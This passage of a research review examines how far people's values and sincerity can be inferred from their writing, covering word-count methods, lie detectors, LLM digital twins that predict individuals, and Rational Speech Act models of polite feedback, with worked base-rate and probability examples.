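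Kovaz also reduced each count to whether a participant had used any word of that kind. This makes sense for swearing but discards most of the information about common words. The workers used 0.75 positive emotion words per post and supplied nearly five posts each. If those words were scattered at random, only about 3% of the workers would have used none. The words are spread less evenly in real posts, but a measure that gives most people the same score can't distinguish anxious people from relaxed ones.

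Kovaz acknowledges that the reminders may have failed simply because participants knew that nobody would publish the new post. Participants could also have chosen not to copy in embarrassing posts.

Even long posts would not have solved every problem. LIWC gives "I am very happy" and "I am not happy" the same score for positive emotion. If Marit writes "Gave to the food bank again today", she looks generous mostly because of the word "again", which belongs to none of the categories Kovaz tested. About 30% of the posts also came with a picture, which LIWC did not analyze.

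### Cheerful updates

An earlier study, *Managing Impressions and Relationships on Facebook* (Bazarova, Taft and colleagues, 2013), did find a sign of self-presentation. It collected status updates, wall posts and private messages from 79 people, who reported how concerned they had been about their self-presentation in each message. The more concerned they were about a status update, the more positive emotion words it tended to contain. Concern was not related to negative emotion words in the updates, although updates contained fewer of these than wall posts or private messages did.

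Both results could be right, because Bazarova and colleagues asked about concern over a particular message, while Kovaz asked about concern in general. Somebody who rarely worries about appearances may still word one announcement carefully, and a general questionnaire would miss that.

Bazarova and colleagues suggest that people share positive emotions strategically when they write in public. But the occasion could also explain why positive words go with concern about self-presentation. A woman announcing her engagement will use words like "happy" and "love", and will care how the announcement comes across, without exaggerating anything. A model that used cheerful words as a sign of performance would discount her post when she was being most sincere.

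The same study found a subtler audience effect on Facebook walls, where other people can read the posts. Writers there used more wording that signals closeness with people they knew well than with people they knew less well, a difference that didn't appear in private messages. Perhaps friends don't need to show each other that they are close, but want others to notice. Even so, the friendships that writers display in public are usually real.

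### Recognising people who adjust

Self-monitoring is the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to the audience. Psychologists usually measure it with a questionnaire that Mark Snyder published in 1974. *Predicting self-monitoring skills using textual posts on Facebook* (He, Glas and colleagues, 2014) tried to predict people's scores from their posts. Its model classified people the same way as the questionnaire about 60% of the time.

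How good 60% accuracy is depends on the sizes of the groups, which the abstract doesn't give. With two groups of equal size, guessing would be right half the time, so using the posts would add one correct answer in ten. If 60% of the users belonged to one group, a program could do just as well by putting everybody in that group, without using the posts. The 60% therefore doesn't establish that the model beat chance by a useful amount.

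The best predictors of self-monitoring scores were emoticons, internet slang and words about family. These may depend more on who the writer is than on how much they adjust to an audience. For instance, if younger people use more slang and also score higher on self-monitoring, a program could predict their scores from signs of their age. It would then overestimate the score of a young person who never adjusts to an audience.

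Image-conscious people tend to disclose less on Facebook, but this too is a weak sign. *Modeling Self-Disclosure in Social Networking Sites* reports a correlation of −0.19 between image-consciousness and disclosure among 2,878 users whose posts a machine rated for disclosure. Someone using those ratings to pick the more image-conscious of two users would be right about 56% of the time.

The model's measure of disclosure is a poor fit for values, though. It was trained on human ratings of 2,000 posts, and the topic that lowered its score most was Christianity, with words such as "christ" and "the lord". A topic with words like "purpose", "soul" and "human" also lowered the score. A devout person who posts about faith every day would be scored as reserved, even though faith may be what matters most to them.

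In a study with 509 Mechanical Turk workers, *Am I who I say I am?*, Hall and Caton (2017) analysed participants' Facebook posts and report indicators that people adapt their image to an audience. Their model used survey answers as well as words to classify people on the Big Five personality traits, with 74.6% accuracy. That figure doesn't measure how often anyone could spot a post that misrepresents its writer.

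### Programs that look for lies

Research on lies has a clearer benchmark, because researchers can ask people to write things they know are untrue. People who rely on intuition detect lies only slightly better than chance, but programs seem to do much better. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which 3,653 models averaged 74.4% accuracy. The paper's own classifier, trained to separate accounts of real events from invented ones, was right 78% of the time.

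Much of the theory behind such programs is about events. Someone who remembers a day at the beach can mention the smell of sunscreen and the name of the café, while someone inventing the day tends to give less detail. Marit's claim that generosity holds a town together doesn't describe an event, so she has no such details to remember or invent.

Opinions are a closer comparison. Pfründer and colleagues cite older classifiers that separated honest from dishonest opinions about abortion and the death penalty with 65 to 70% accuracy. But *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) suggests that many such successes may come from how researchers collected the texts. In some collections, for example, real customers wrote the honest hotel reviews and recruited writers wrote the dishonest ones, so a program could score well by recognising recruited writers.

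To avoid this, they asked people to argue for a given statement and to report whether they believed it, so honest and dishonest writers had the same task. The researchers counted a text as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief, even if the statement was true. Because arguing for a position can change the writer's mind, they asked about beliefs before and after writing in two of their three collections, one in German and one in English.

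The usual signs of lying, such as fewer first-person pronouns and vaguer language, barely correlated with whether writers believed their own arguments. In other collections, some signs were weakly predictive, but they differed from one collection to the next. Simple classifiers, older language models and instruction-following large language models all performed close to chance on the new texts, although some had done well on established collections.

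The large language models, including the larger ones, mostly labelled texts as honest. When prompted to reason step by step, they leaned towards labelling texts as deceptive instead. In their explanations, they treated factual accuracy and personal opinions as evidence of honesty. Counting opinions as evidence of honesty would be a serious weakness when judging statements about one's values, because nearly all such statements are personal opinions.

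These arguments concerned beliefs about facts, and the writers were assigned a side instead of choosing one to look good. Somebody who praises generosity to please a manager might leave traces that a writer arguing an assigned side doesn't. Still, the study is a better guide to Marit's post than the 74.4% average, since her post gives reasons for a view instead of recounting an experience.

### Two writers and one sentence

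Suppose Marit and her colleague Per both post "Everyone who can give should give." Marit means it, but Per thinks charity is a waste of money and posts the sentence to help him get a promotion. A program that reads only the sentence must give both posts the same score, so whether it rates them sincere or insincere, it will be wrong about one of them.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes the point more general:

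odds of insincerity after reading = odds before reading × (chance that an insincere writer would produce this text ÷ chance that a sincere writer would)

If both kinds of writer are equally likely to produce the text, the fraction is 1 and reading the text doesn't change the odds of which kind wrote it. A sign is useful only to the extent that one kind of writer is more likely to produce it than the other.

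Skilled performers try to make their writing read like sincere writing. Per wants to sound like somebody who cares, so he will write what caring people write. If readers learned that insincere posts contain too many cheerful words, he could use fewer. Pfründer and colleagues found that their detector worked less well on statements that people or a language model had rewritten.

Sincere writers can also look like performers. Marit may revise her post four times because the food bank matters to her. A program that treats signs of effort as evidence of performance would then misjudge her, and it would miss a performer who wrote carelessly. If she sincerely overestimates her own generosity, a program that looks for lies would not detect the error, because she believes what she wrote.

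Stronger language models than those tested in 2025 are now available and may detect patterns that the earlier ones missed. A long text would give them more evidence, since Per might eventually contradict himself. But even a stronger model can't distinguish sincerity from self-presentation when both produce the same sentence. Some researchers measure what a profile conveys to readers without trying to infer the truth about its owner, as Madani, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2024) do in *Measuring Dimensions of Self-Presentation in Twitter Bios and their Links to Misinformation Sharing*.

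### How often a detector would accuse sincere writers

Even a detector that works can be wrong about most of the posts it flags as insincere. Suppose a program correctly classifies 74.4% of sincere posts and 74.4% of insincere ones, an optimistic figure for statements about values. The table shows how it would classify 1,000 posts, depending on how many are insincere.

| Insincere posts among 1,000 | Insincere posts it flags | Sincere posts it flags | Share of flagged posts that are sincere |
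|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 372 | 128 | 26% |
| 200 | 149 | 205 | 58% |
| 100 | 74 | 230 | 76% |
| 50 | 37 | 243 | 87% |

Nobody knows how many posts about values are insincere. If one in ten is, a detector that classifies 75% of both sincere and insincere posts correctly would be wrong about three out of four posts it flagged as insincere. With the 78% accuracy of Pfründer and colleagues' classifier, the share would still be 72%. Reducing it to one in ten would require almost 99% accuracy.

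Researchers usually test detectors on collections in which about half the texts are deceptive, as in the first row, so this problem doesn't show up in their accuracy figures. If one post in ten were insincere, a program that called every post sincere would be right 90% of the time without detecting any of the insincere ones.

Checking more of a person's posts can make a false accusation more likely. If the errors were independent, a sincere writer with ten posts would have a 95% chance of being falsely accused at least once. Requiring several flags before accusing anyone would help only if the errors were independent. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which people using a second language gave simpler, less detailed accounts that resembled lies even when they were true. A detector that relied on such signs would repeat the same mistake across an honest second-language writer's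 posts.

A model that estimates values doesn't have to accuse anybody, and could treat a flag as weak evidence. Suppose that the post expresses benevolence at 5, that sincere writers hold it at 5 and insincere ones at 2, and that one writer in ten is insincere. Before running the detector, the best estimate for the writer is

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7

A flag raises the chance of insincerity from 10% to 24%, which lowers the estimate to about 4.3. Without a flag, the estimate rises to about 4.9. A correction of that size does little harm to a sincere writer, but it depends on knowing that insincere writers hold the value at 2. The detector can't provide that number, but what the same person writes to other readers might provide it.

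## Language models that predict a person from their writing

A large language model can use Marit's post to predict what she would say about something else, rather than to judge whether the post is sincere. Researchers give the model a person's writing, tell it to answer as that person, and ask it new questions. They call a model set up this way a digital twin.

A twin of Marit could give sensible answers because it has learned something about her from her posts. It could also ignore the posts and answer as most people would, and its answers would often still be sensible, because most people are close to average on most things.

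Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, tried to find out which of these happens. They used 125 Facebook users who had shared their posts and their scores on a Big Five personality questionnaire, so their evidence is about personality, not values. Each user had at least 25 posts, typically totalling about 870 words. The researchers tested GPT-4 and three much smaller models (Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral). For each user, each model read the posts and answered a 60-item questionnaire as that user. The researchers turned the answers into trait scores from 1 to 5 and compared them with the user's own scores.

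### How guessing the average looks accurate

Suppose five people have these security scores on a seven-point scale, and two models try to predict them.

| Person | Actual score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Jonas | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Ana | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Marit | 4.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Lea | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Average error | | 1 | 1 |

Model A predicts the group's average for everyone, without using anything they wrote. Model B ranks all five people correctly but rates each one a point too high. Both models have an average error of 1 point. On a scale with a range of 6 points, that amounts to an accuracy of 1 − 1/6, or 83%, which makes even Model A sound impressive.

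The two models differ in correlation, which is 1 for Model B and which researchers count as 0 for Model A because its answers don't vary. Di Cursi and colleagues chose not to report correlations, because they can look low on a short scale even when errors are small. Instead, they compared the models' errors with those from simpler guesses, which included the middle of the scale, the average from a survey of more than 130,000 internet users, and scores drawn at random to match that survey. They also had each model answer the questionnaire without any posts.

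They relied mainly on the random draws, which are easy to beat. If a model gave each of the five people above a score picked at random from the five actual scores, its average error would be 1.44, compared with 1 for always answering 4. When scores follow a bell curve, the average error from random draws is √2 times the error from always guessing the average. A model can therefore beat random draws comfortably by guessing the average for everyone, without using any information about the individual.

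The comparison with models given no posts is more informative. For openness, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 when it was given the posts and answered one question at a time. That was lower than the 0.68 for random draws, but Gemma and Llama had errors of only 0.47 without any posts.

Posts did help in some cases. GPT-4's error on agreeableness fell from 0.69 to 0.60. Llama's fell from 1.33 to 0.68 when it answered the whole questionnaire at once, but that was still higher than Gemma's error without posts (0.57). Perhaps Llama inferred something from the posts about the people who wrote them, or perhaps any ordinary person's posts would have made its answers more ordinary. The researchers could have tested this by giving Llama someone else's posts.

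### People far from the average

Always answering 4 works well for Ana and badly for Per and Lea. To check for this pattern, Di Cursi and colleagues calculated errors separately for users with low, middling and high scores. GPT-4's error on openness was 0.50 overall, but about 1.1 for the lowest-scoring quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the highest quarter. The typical user in this sample scored 4.25 out of 5, so a model that rated everyone as very open would produce similar errors.

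The models generally did better with people who scored near the middle than with people at either end. The clearest exception was GPT-4 on agreeableness, where the posts particularly helped with low scorers. Weakness at the extremes would matter a great deal for values, because a twin is least necessary for somebody with ordinary priorities, and one that drifts towards the average will be most wrong about a person who puts tradition above everything else.

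The researchers also replaced the posts with the user's actual trait scores, so the models didn't have to infer them from text. GPT-4 could then answer in character for extraversion and neuroticism, even for people with very low or high scores. The smaller models often gave near-average answers for people at one end of the scale or the other. Uninformative posts therefore can't explain all of the smaller models' failures with posts, since these models also had trouble when given the correct scores.

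In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found the same bunching around typical answers in a much larger test, with 19 new studies of 1,784 Americans. They measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. Each person's digital twin was a copy of GPT-4.1 that was given the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions instead of anything the person had written. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's.

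The researchers measured accuracy as in the 83% example above, and also calculated how well the twins' answers correlated with those of their humans.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 facts such as age, education and party | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

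A model given no information about a person was nearly as accurate as one given 500 of that person's answers. (The first model's correlation is slightly above zero because people sometimes saw different versions of a question.) But the extra information helped the twins rank people. For example, on a rating of how little control people felt they had, the correlation rose from 0.11 with only the 14 facts to 0.56 with all the answers, while accuracy rose by less than two percentage points.

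Even so, the average correlation of 0.20 is low. With that correlation, a twin would identify which of two people scored higher about 56% of the time.

### More information and newer models

If digital twins' predictions stay close to the average because the twins have too little text to work from, longer texts should make them more accurate. Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 increasing amounts of text from the six people with the longest sets of posts. Its errors did not fall steadily, but six people are too few to settle whether longer texts help.

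Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, used transcripts of interviews in which 518 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 estimated each person's Big Five traits. The highest correlation between the models' estimates and people's own questionnaire answers was 0.25 for a trait (conscientiousness) and 0.27 for a single question (about being lazy). The questionnaire had only ten questions, two for each trait, so even a good model would have been measured against a rather unreliable benchmark.

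They also tested GPT-4o Mini on transcripts of different lengths. With the first 100 tokens (words or parts of words), most correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 tokens, they rose to about 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness. The full interviews gave lower correlations and larger errors than the 1,000-token excerpts, so the model didn't make good use of the additional text.

GPT-4o Mini also gave nearly the same scores when the researchers repeated the test. This consistency does not show that the scores are accurate, because Model A in the table would be perfectly consistent too.

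*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that more information helps. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey, using Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3. In the best set-up, the correlation between Qwen 3's answers and people's own rose from 0.30 with basic demographic facts to 0.59 with all the available answers, more than 700 per person. At 0.59, comparing two people's twins would identify the higher-scoring person about 70% of the time. Personal information raised accuracy by up to 11 percentage points over the same model without it, compared with 1.4 points in Peng's studies.

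Kinzinger and Hartmann set an easier task, however, because they chose their 183 test questions at random from the same survey that supplied the information for the twins. A twin given the number of rooms in somebody's home can predict the rent fairly well. Peng's twins had to predict answers in new studies, often on subjects the earlier questions hadn't covered. Using a model to predict Marit's view of inheritance tax from her posts about the food bank is closer to Peng's test.

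Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe a study by Park and colleagues, who gave models the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. Because people don't answer a survey identically when they retake it two weeks later, the models' accuracy was measured against people's own consistency. By that measure, models given the transcripts reached 83% on a general social survey, while models given only demographic facts reached 74%. This is encouraging for predictions from people's own words, but as Peng and colleagues point out, the transcripts are not public, so outsiders can't check how many of the survey's questions the interviews had already covered.

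Newer language models have improved more at predicting groups than at predicting individuals. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3.8-27B with an earlier model from each family. The models predicted how 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans rated the two parties and how they thought the other side would rate them. The models were given facts such as party and age, but nothing these people had written. All three newer models estimated the differences between the parties more accurately, and GPT's average error fell from 44.8 to 23.3 points. The average correlation with individuals' answers, after allowing for their party, rose from 0.19 to 0.22 for GPT and from 0.02 to 0.11 for Llama, but fell from 0.20 to 0.19 for Qwen.

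Wang and colleagues also give an example from twins based on GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of the model Peng used. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects decisions, the wording changed the twins' answers by 0.94 standard deviations and people's by 0.76, so the twins reproduced the effect quite well. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between their answers and their twins' answers was 0.003, so the twins' answers did not predict who would answer higher or lower than the rest.

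Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their highest correlation, 0.23, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down. Stronger models than these are now in use. The low correlations apply to particular models and tests and don't set a limit on what a person's writing can reveal.

### From comments to unseen judgments

Predicting how a person will judge a new situation is closer to inferring their values than predicting their personality score is, because such situations often set one value against another. Lee and Goldwasser (2025) attempted this in *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs*, using comments from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They sorted 18,669 judgments by the eight most active commenters into "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

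The SOLAR system uses a language model to identify which values conflict in each situation and which of them the commenter favoured. It then groups similar values into 111 broader ones, such as personal autonomy and freedom. Given a new situation, SOLAR identifies the values in conflict and retrieves the five most relevant trade-offs from the commenter's history. GPT-4o uses these to predict the commenter's judgment.

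For example, suppose a commenter once defended a man who skipped his cousin's wedding to save money. The new situation concerns a woman who won't lend her brother her car. A search by topic would look for other stories about cars, but SOLAR could find the wedding comment, because both stories set family duty against a person's freedom to decide for themselves. The commenter ranked that freedom above family duty, and Marit's post about generosity leaves out this kind of ranking.

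About two thirds of the judgments were "acceptable". To avoid rewarding a program that always gave that answer, Lee and Goldwasser used macro F1, which scores how well a program identifies each kind of judgment and averages the two scores. Always predicting "acceptable" would score about 40 out of 100. The table shows GPT-4o's scores when it was given different information, for all test situations and for the controversial ones, in which fewer than 70% of the forum's commenters agreed.

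| What GPT-4o read | All situations | Controversial situations |
|---|---|---|
| Comments by random people | 72.2 | 52.7 |
| Random comments by the same person | 75.0 | 55.4 |
| The person's comments on similar situations | 76.8 | 55.7 |
| The same, chosen to include different judgments | 77.4 | 57.5 |
| The person's history in terms of Schwartz's ten values | 75.8 | 55.0 |
| The person's value trade-offs (SOLAR) | 78.1 | 60.6 |

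GPT-4o scored 72 when given strangers' comments, so most of its success came from general opinion about what is acceptable. The commenter's own history added at most 6 points. On controversial situations, where general opinion helps less, it added 8 points, but the resulting score of 61 was barely better than the 60 from RoBERTa, the 2019 model, after training on each commenter's judgments.

Translating the comments into Schwartz's ten values gave slightly worse predictions than using the comments themselves. Lee and Goldwasser suspect that ten values are too coarse for everyday quarrels. The value labels might also have been wrong, since nobody checked them by hand.

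The commenters seemed to have different priorities. One put respect for boundaries ahead of social expectations in 90% of the cases where the two conflicted, and another did so in only 45%. However, each of the eight had left at least 1,782 judgments, and few people leave nearly that much evidence.

Lee and Goldwasser also tested SOLAR only on further public comments in the same forum. As with Boyd's Facebook posts, both sides of the comparison came from the same public writing, so a prediction of harshness would count as correct even if the commenter put that harshness on for the forum's readers.

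*AI and My Values* instead used people's own judgment as the benchmark. Its 20 participants had chatted with a chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4. They read answers that a model had written on their behalf to questions such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society, and rated how much each answer was like them, from 1 to 6, without knowing what it was based on. On questions the participants had made up, answers based on their chats averaged 4.8 and answers based on their value questionnaires averaged 4.6. Answers based on views opposite to theirs averaged 2.3.

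Answers based on random values still got 3.7, which is above the middle of the scale. Some participants found these answers pleasant and general enough to suit almost anybody. The ratings also mixed content and style, so a twin could score highly by copying a participant's phrasing. A stricter test would have included answers based on another participant's chats.

*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that making an AI twin sound more like its owner doesn't help it judge people as the owner would. The study used Qwen3.8-27B to create twins of 710 people from personal details and excerpts of their recorded video calls with strangers. Each twin then predicted how much its owner had liked a new stranger after a different call. The twins' ratings correlated with the owners' at about 0.23. But when two people had met, their twins correctly predicted which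 had liked the other more in only 53 to 54% of cases, which could be chance. After extra training to make the twins talk more like their owners, their simulated conversations predicted less accurately how much the real pair had liked each other.

### Telling the sources of error apart

A twin may overestimate Marit's generosity because she exaggerated it for her readers, because the model leans towards socially approved answers whoever it is imitating, or because it had too little text to go on.

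Peng and colleagues found signs of such a lean. Their twins were more likely than the human participants to express trust in other people and willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and they under-reported Netflix and TikTok use. The twins' answers also correlated less well with people's own when one answer clearly looked better than another. Zhu and colleagues found that models placed nearly 300 too many people in the top group for agreeableness and conscientiousness, where only about 100 belonged. These distortions resemble impression management, but they come from the model rather than the writer. A twin could therefore make Marit sound more generous than she is, even after reading her most honest note.

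A simple formula shows how the three errors combine:

estimate = *w* × what the text conveys + (1 − *w*) × the model's default

Here *w* is the weight the model gives to the text, and it should rise from 0 towards 1 as the text gets longer. Suppose Marit holds benevolence at 4, her private messages convey 4, her public posts convey 5, and the model's default for everyone is 5.5. Suppose also that *w* is 0.5 for a short text and 0.9 for a long one.

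| What the model reads | Short text | Long text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Public posts | 5.25 | 5.05 |
| Private messages | 4.75 | 4.15 |

The first row shows the model's default estimate. If people's private answers averaged 4.5, a default of 5.5 would be a full point too high, rather than just a guess at the average. Comparing short with long texts shows how much of the error comes from having too little text. More public posts help only a little, because they move the estimate closer to 5 rather than to 4.

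Comparing Marit's public and private texts shows the effect of her self-presentation. She adds a full point in public, but when the texts are short, the model's two estimates differ by only half a point because they depend little on what she wrote. A researcher using such a model could therefore conclude that people hardly adjust to their readers.

The studies above tested parts of this design. Di Cursi and colleagues and Peng and colleagues ran models without personal information, and Zhu and colleagues varied the length of the text. Ye and colleagues swapped information between people. When they gave a twin information about how highly its owner had rated past partners, its ratings correlated with the owner's at 0.28. When they gave it another person's history instead, the correlation fell to almost zero. Swapping is a better test than removing the text because it shows whether the model's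 accuracy depends on having the right person's information.

A twin may fail because it has too little information or because it uses good information badly. To find out which, researchers can give the same information to an ordinary statistical model. Peng and colleagues trained one on up to 650 people's actual answers to each new question, an advantage the twins didn't have. Its predictions for other people still had a correlation below 0.29 with their actual answers. So even the 500 earlier answers contained only limited information about the new questions, though the statistical model may have missed some of it as well.

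None of these studies deliberately varied the audience. Koo and colleagues' study of private chats compared different readers, but the topics changed with the reader. Di Cursi's users wrote for Facebook friends, Lee and Goldwasser's commenters for one forum, and the participants in *AI and My Values* for a chatbot. Zhu's participants talked to an interviewer, and Ye's talked to strangers in recorded calls. People in the remaining studies answered researchers' questions.

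To fill in the whole table, researchers would need public and private texts of equal length, by the same people and on the same topics, as well as private answers to check the estimates against. SOLAR's commenters could provide some of this data if they agreed to judge a few dozen new situations anonymously. If SOLAR predicted their public judgments better than their anonymous ones, its predictions would partly reflect how they present themselves on the forum.

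## Inferring a speaker's opinion from polite feedback

The digital twins in the previous section had no explicit step for inferring why someone wrote something. People often do this in conversation. If a kind friend calls a cake "good", the baker may suspect that the friend found it mediocre. Cognitive scientists have turned this reasoning into formulas that estimate a speaker's opinion and motive together, and have tested them mostly on feedback about cakes, talks and poems.

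### Listeners who reason backwards

The formulas belong to the Rational Speech Act framework, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. In *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) explain it with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker must identify one of them with a single word and says "blue". The word describes both blue objects equally well. But a speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else, while no single word identifies the blue square. The listener should therefore give the blue square a probability of 60%.

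The calculation starts with an imaginary literal listener, who believes whatever the words mean. The speaker chooses a remark by its expected effect on that listener. A second listener then reasons backwards from the remark to what the speaker probably thinks.

In the version for polite feedback, the speaker wants to inform the listener and also to make the listener feel good:

literal listener: *L*₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ fit(*u*, *s*) × *P*(*s*)

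speaker: *S*(*u* | *s*, *φ*) ∝ exp(*α* × [*φ* × ln *L*₀(*s* | *u*) + (1 − *φ*) × *V*(*u*)])

second listener: *L*₁(*s*, *φ* | *u*) ∝ *S*(*u* | *s*, *φ*) × *P*(*s*) × *P*(*φ*)

where

- *s* is the quality of the work in the speaker's eyes, and *u* is the remark;
- fit(*u*, *s*) is how well the remark describes that quality, from 0 to 1;
- *P*(*s*) and *P*(*φ*) are how probable each quality and each motive seemed beforehand;
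- *φ* (phi) is the weight on informing, from 0 for a speaker who only wants to please to 1 for one who only wants to inform;
- *V*(*u*) is how good the literal listener would feel, on average, after the remark;
- *α* is how consistently the speaker picks the best remark;
- ∝ means that one scales the results so that they add up to 1.

This speaker resembles the student in Braghieri's signalling model, except that the student wants esteem and this speaker wants the listener to be happy.

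### A friend calls a poor talk "good"

Suppose Marit gives a talk and asks Jonas how it was. He thinks it was poor but says "good". Before he answers, she considers it equally likely that he found the talk poor (one star), middling (two) or strong (three). He could have said "bad", "okay" or "good". The table shows what a literal listener would conclude from each remark.

| Remark | Poor | Middling | Strong | Average stars |
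|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| "Okay" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| "Good" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.6 |

Let *α* be 1, and let the average number of stars measure how good a remark makes Marit feel. If Jonas is blunt (*φ* = 1), the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so he chooses remarks with the probabilities in the columns. He calls a poor talk "good" 10% of the time, a middling one 20% and a strong one 70%.

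If Jonas is kind, with *φ* = 0.25, the score for calling a poor talk "good" is

0.25 × ln 0.1 + 0.75 × 2.6 = −0.576 + 1.950 = 1.374

and exp(1.374) is 3.95. The same calculation gives 3.00 for "okay" and 2.61 for "bad". He therefore calls a poor talk "good" with probability 3.95 ÷ (3.95 + 3.00 + 2.61) = 0.413. For a middling talk the probability is 0.445, and for a strong one 0.583.

Marit can now reason backwards. If she knows that he is kind, the probability that he found the talk poor is

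0.413 ÷ (0.413 + 0.445 + 0.583) = 0.29

If she thinks he is as likely to be blunt as kind, she adds the probabilities for the two types before dividing:

(0.100 + 0.413) ÷ (0.513 + 0.645 + 1.283) = 0.21

| Jonas's opinion of the talk | Before he speaks | "Good" from a blunt friend | "Good" from a kind friend | "Good" from a friend of unknown type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 33% | 10% | 29% | 21% |
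| Middling | 33% | 20% | 31% | 26% |
| Strong | 33% | 70% | 40% | 53% |

She learns very little from the kind friend's "good." If he cared only about her feelings (*φ* = 0), she would learn nothing, because he would choose his words the same way whatever he thought of the talk.

She also learns something about Jonas from the remark. Kind friends say "good" more often than blunt ones, so the probability that he is kind rises from 50% to 59%. If she later watches a recording and realises that he must have found the talk poor, that probability rises to 81%. If he had said "bad", she could have been 61% sure that he found the talk poor. Unflattering remarks are more convincing from a friend of unknown type, because they suggest that the friend is blunt.

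### Guessing the opinion or the motive

In *Talking with tact*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2016) tested whether people reason this way. In one experiment, 35 people read that Bob wanted to be honest, nice or mean, and that he had called Ann's cake or talk "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" or "amazing". They guessed how many hearts out of five he would really give it.

People discounted praise from a nice Bob, and discounted stronger praise more. They believed a nice Bob's "bad" as readily as an honest Bob's. When a mean Bob said "amazing", they concluded the cake was below average, presumably because they thought he was being sarcastic. The formulas don't account for sarcasm and failed in this case. The formulas explained 97% of the variation in people's average guesses about the honest and nice Bobs, and 91% when the mean Bob was included.

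In another experiment, 45 people saw both the remark and Bob's real opinion and judged his motives. They rated him most honest when his words matched his opinion, and nicer the more positive his words were. They considered a truthful "amazing" both honest and nice, but a truthful "terrible" honest and not especially mean. The formulas define niceness and meanness as exact opposites, so they could not reproduce this asymmetry, though they accounted for 82% of the variation in the ratings.

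Yoon and colleagues fitted some of the numbers in the formulas to the same answers they used to test them, which makes the agreement look better than it would on new answers. They also always told people either the motive or the opinion. Neither experiment tested how people infer both at once, as Marit has to when she doesn't know what sort of friend Jonas is.

### Wanting to look kind and honest

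A speaker who can't be both truthful and kind may at least want to show that they care about both. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, added this as a third goal:

total = *ω*₁ × informing + *ω*₂ × pleasing + *ω*₃ × self-presentation − cost

The weights *ω* (omega) add up to 1, and longer remarks carry a slightly higher penalty. The self-presentation term is the logarithm of the probability that the listener will infer from the remark the mixture of honesty and kindness the speaker means to convey.

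The third goal can explain remarks such as "It wasn't terrible" about a terrible poem. A blunt speaker would call the poem terrible, and a flatterer would call it amazing. "It wasn't terrible" is less honest than the first and less kind than the second, but it makes the speaker seem to care about both honesty and kindness.

The researchers registered their predictions and analysis in advance and recruited 202 Americans through Mechanical Turk. Each read twelve scenes, such as one in which Bob recites a poem and asks Ann what she thought. They learned how many hearts, from none to three, Ann would really give the poem, and whether she wanted to inform Bob, make him feel good, or both. They then completed her answer by choosing "It was" or "It wasn't", followed by "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing".

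As predicted, people describing bad work used "wasn't" most often when Ann wanted both to inform and to be kind. Yoon and colleagues compared seven versions of the model to see which goals it had to include.

| Goals in the model | Variation in answers explained |
|---|---|
| Informing, pleasing and self-presentation | 97% |
| Informing and self-presentation | 96% |
| Informing and pleasing | 92% |
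| Informing only | 83% |
| Pleasing and self-presentation | 23% |
| Self-presentation only | 23% |
| Pleasing only | 22% |

The percentages for the top models are close partly because people almost never chose some of the answers, and that pattern is easy to predict. Yoon and colleagues therefore also calculated Bayes factors. These compare how probable the answers are under two models, averaged over all the settings each model allows, so flexibility alone doesn't give a model an advantage. The answers were about 69,000 times as probable under the full model as under the runner-up, and only the full model reproduced people's strong preference for phrases like "wasn't terrible" when describing the worst work.

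This is good evidence that the third term improves the predictions, but weaker evidence that it measures a wish to look good. Nobody mentioned such a wish to the participants, who chose words for a fictional speaker, Ann, and had no listener of their own to impress. The fitted weight on self-presentation was highest (0.62) when Ann's only stated aim was to inform, and it exceeded the weight on informing (0.36). People may think about appearances even then, or the term may capture other influences that the model leaves out. In *How to handle the truth*, Carcassi and Franke derive indirect speech from just two goals: being truthful enough and being kind.

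If the third goal is real, correcting for social motives is harder. Yoon and colleagues note that someone who wants to look honest should be more negative than someone who simply is honest, because harsh words are hard to mistake for kindness. Such a speaker might call a middling poem "bad", and a listener who discounted only praise would take the criticism at face value.

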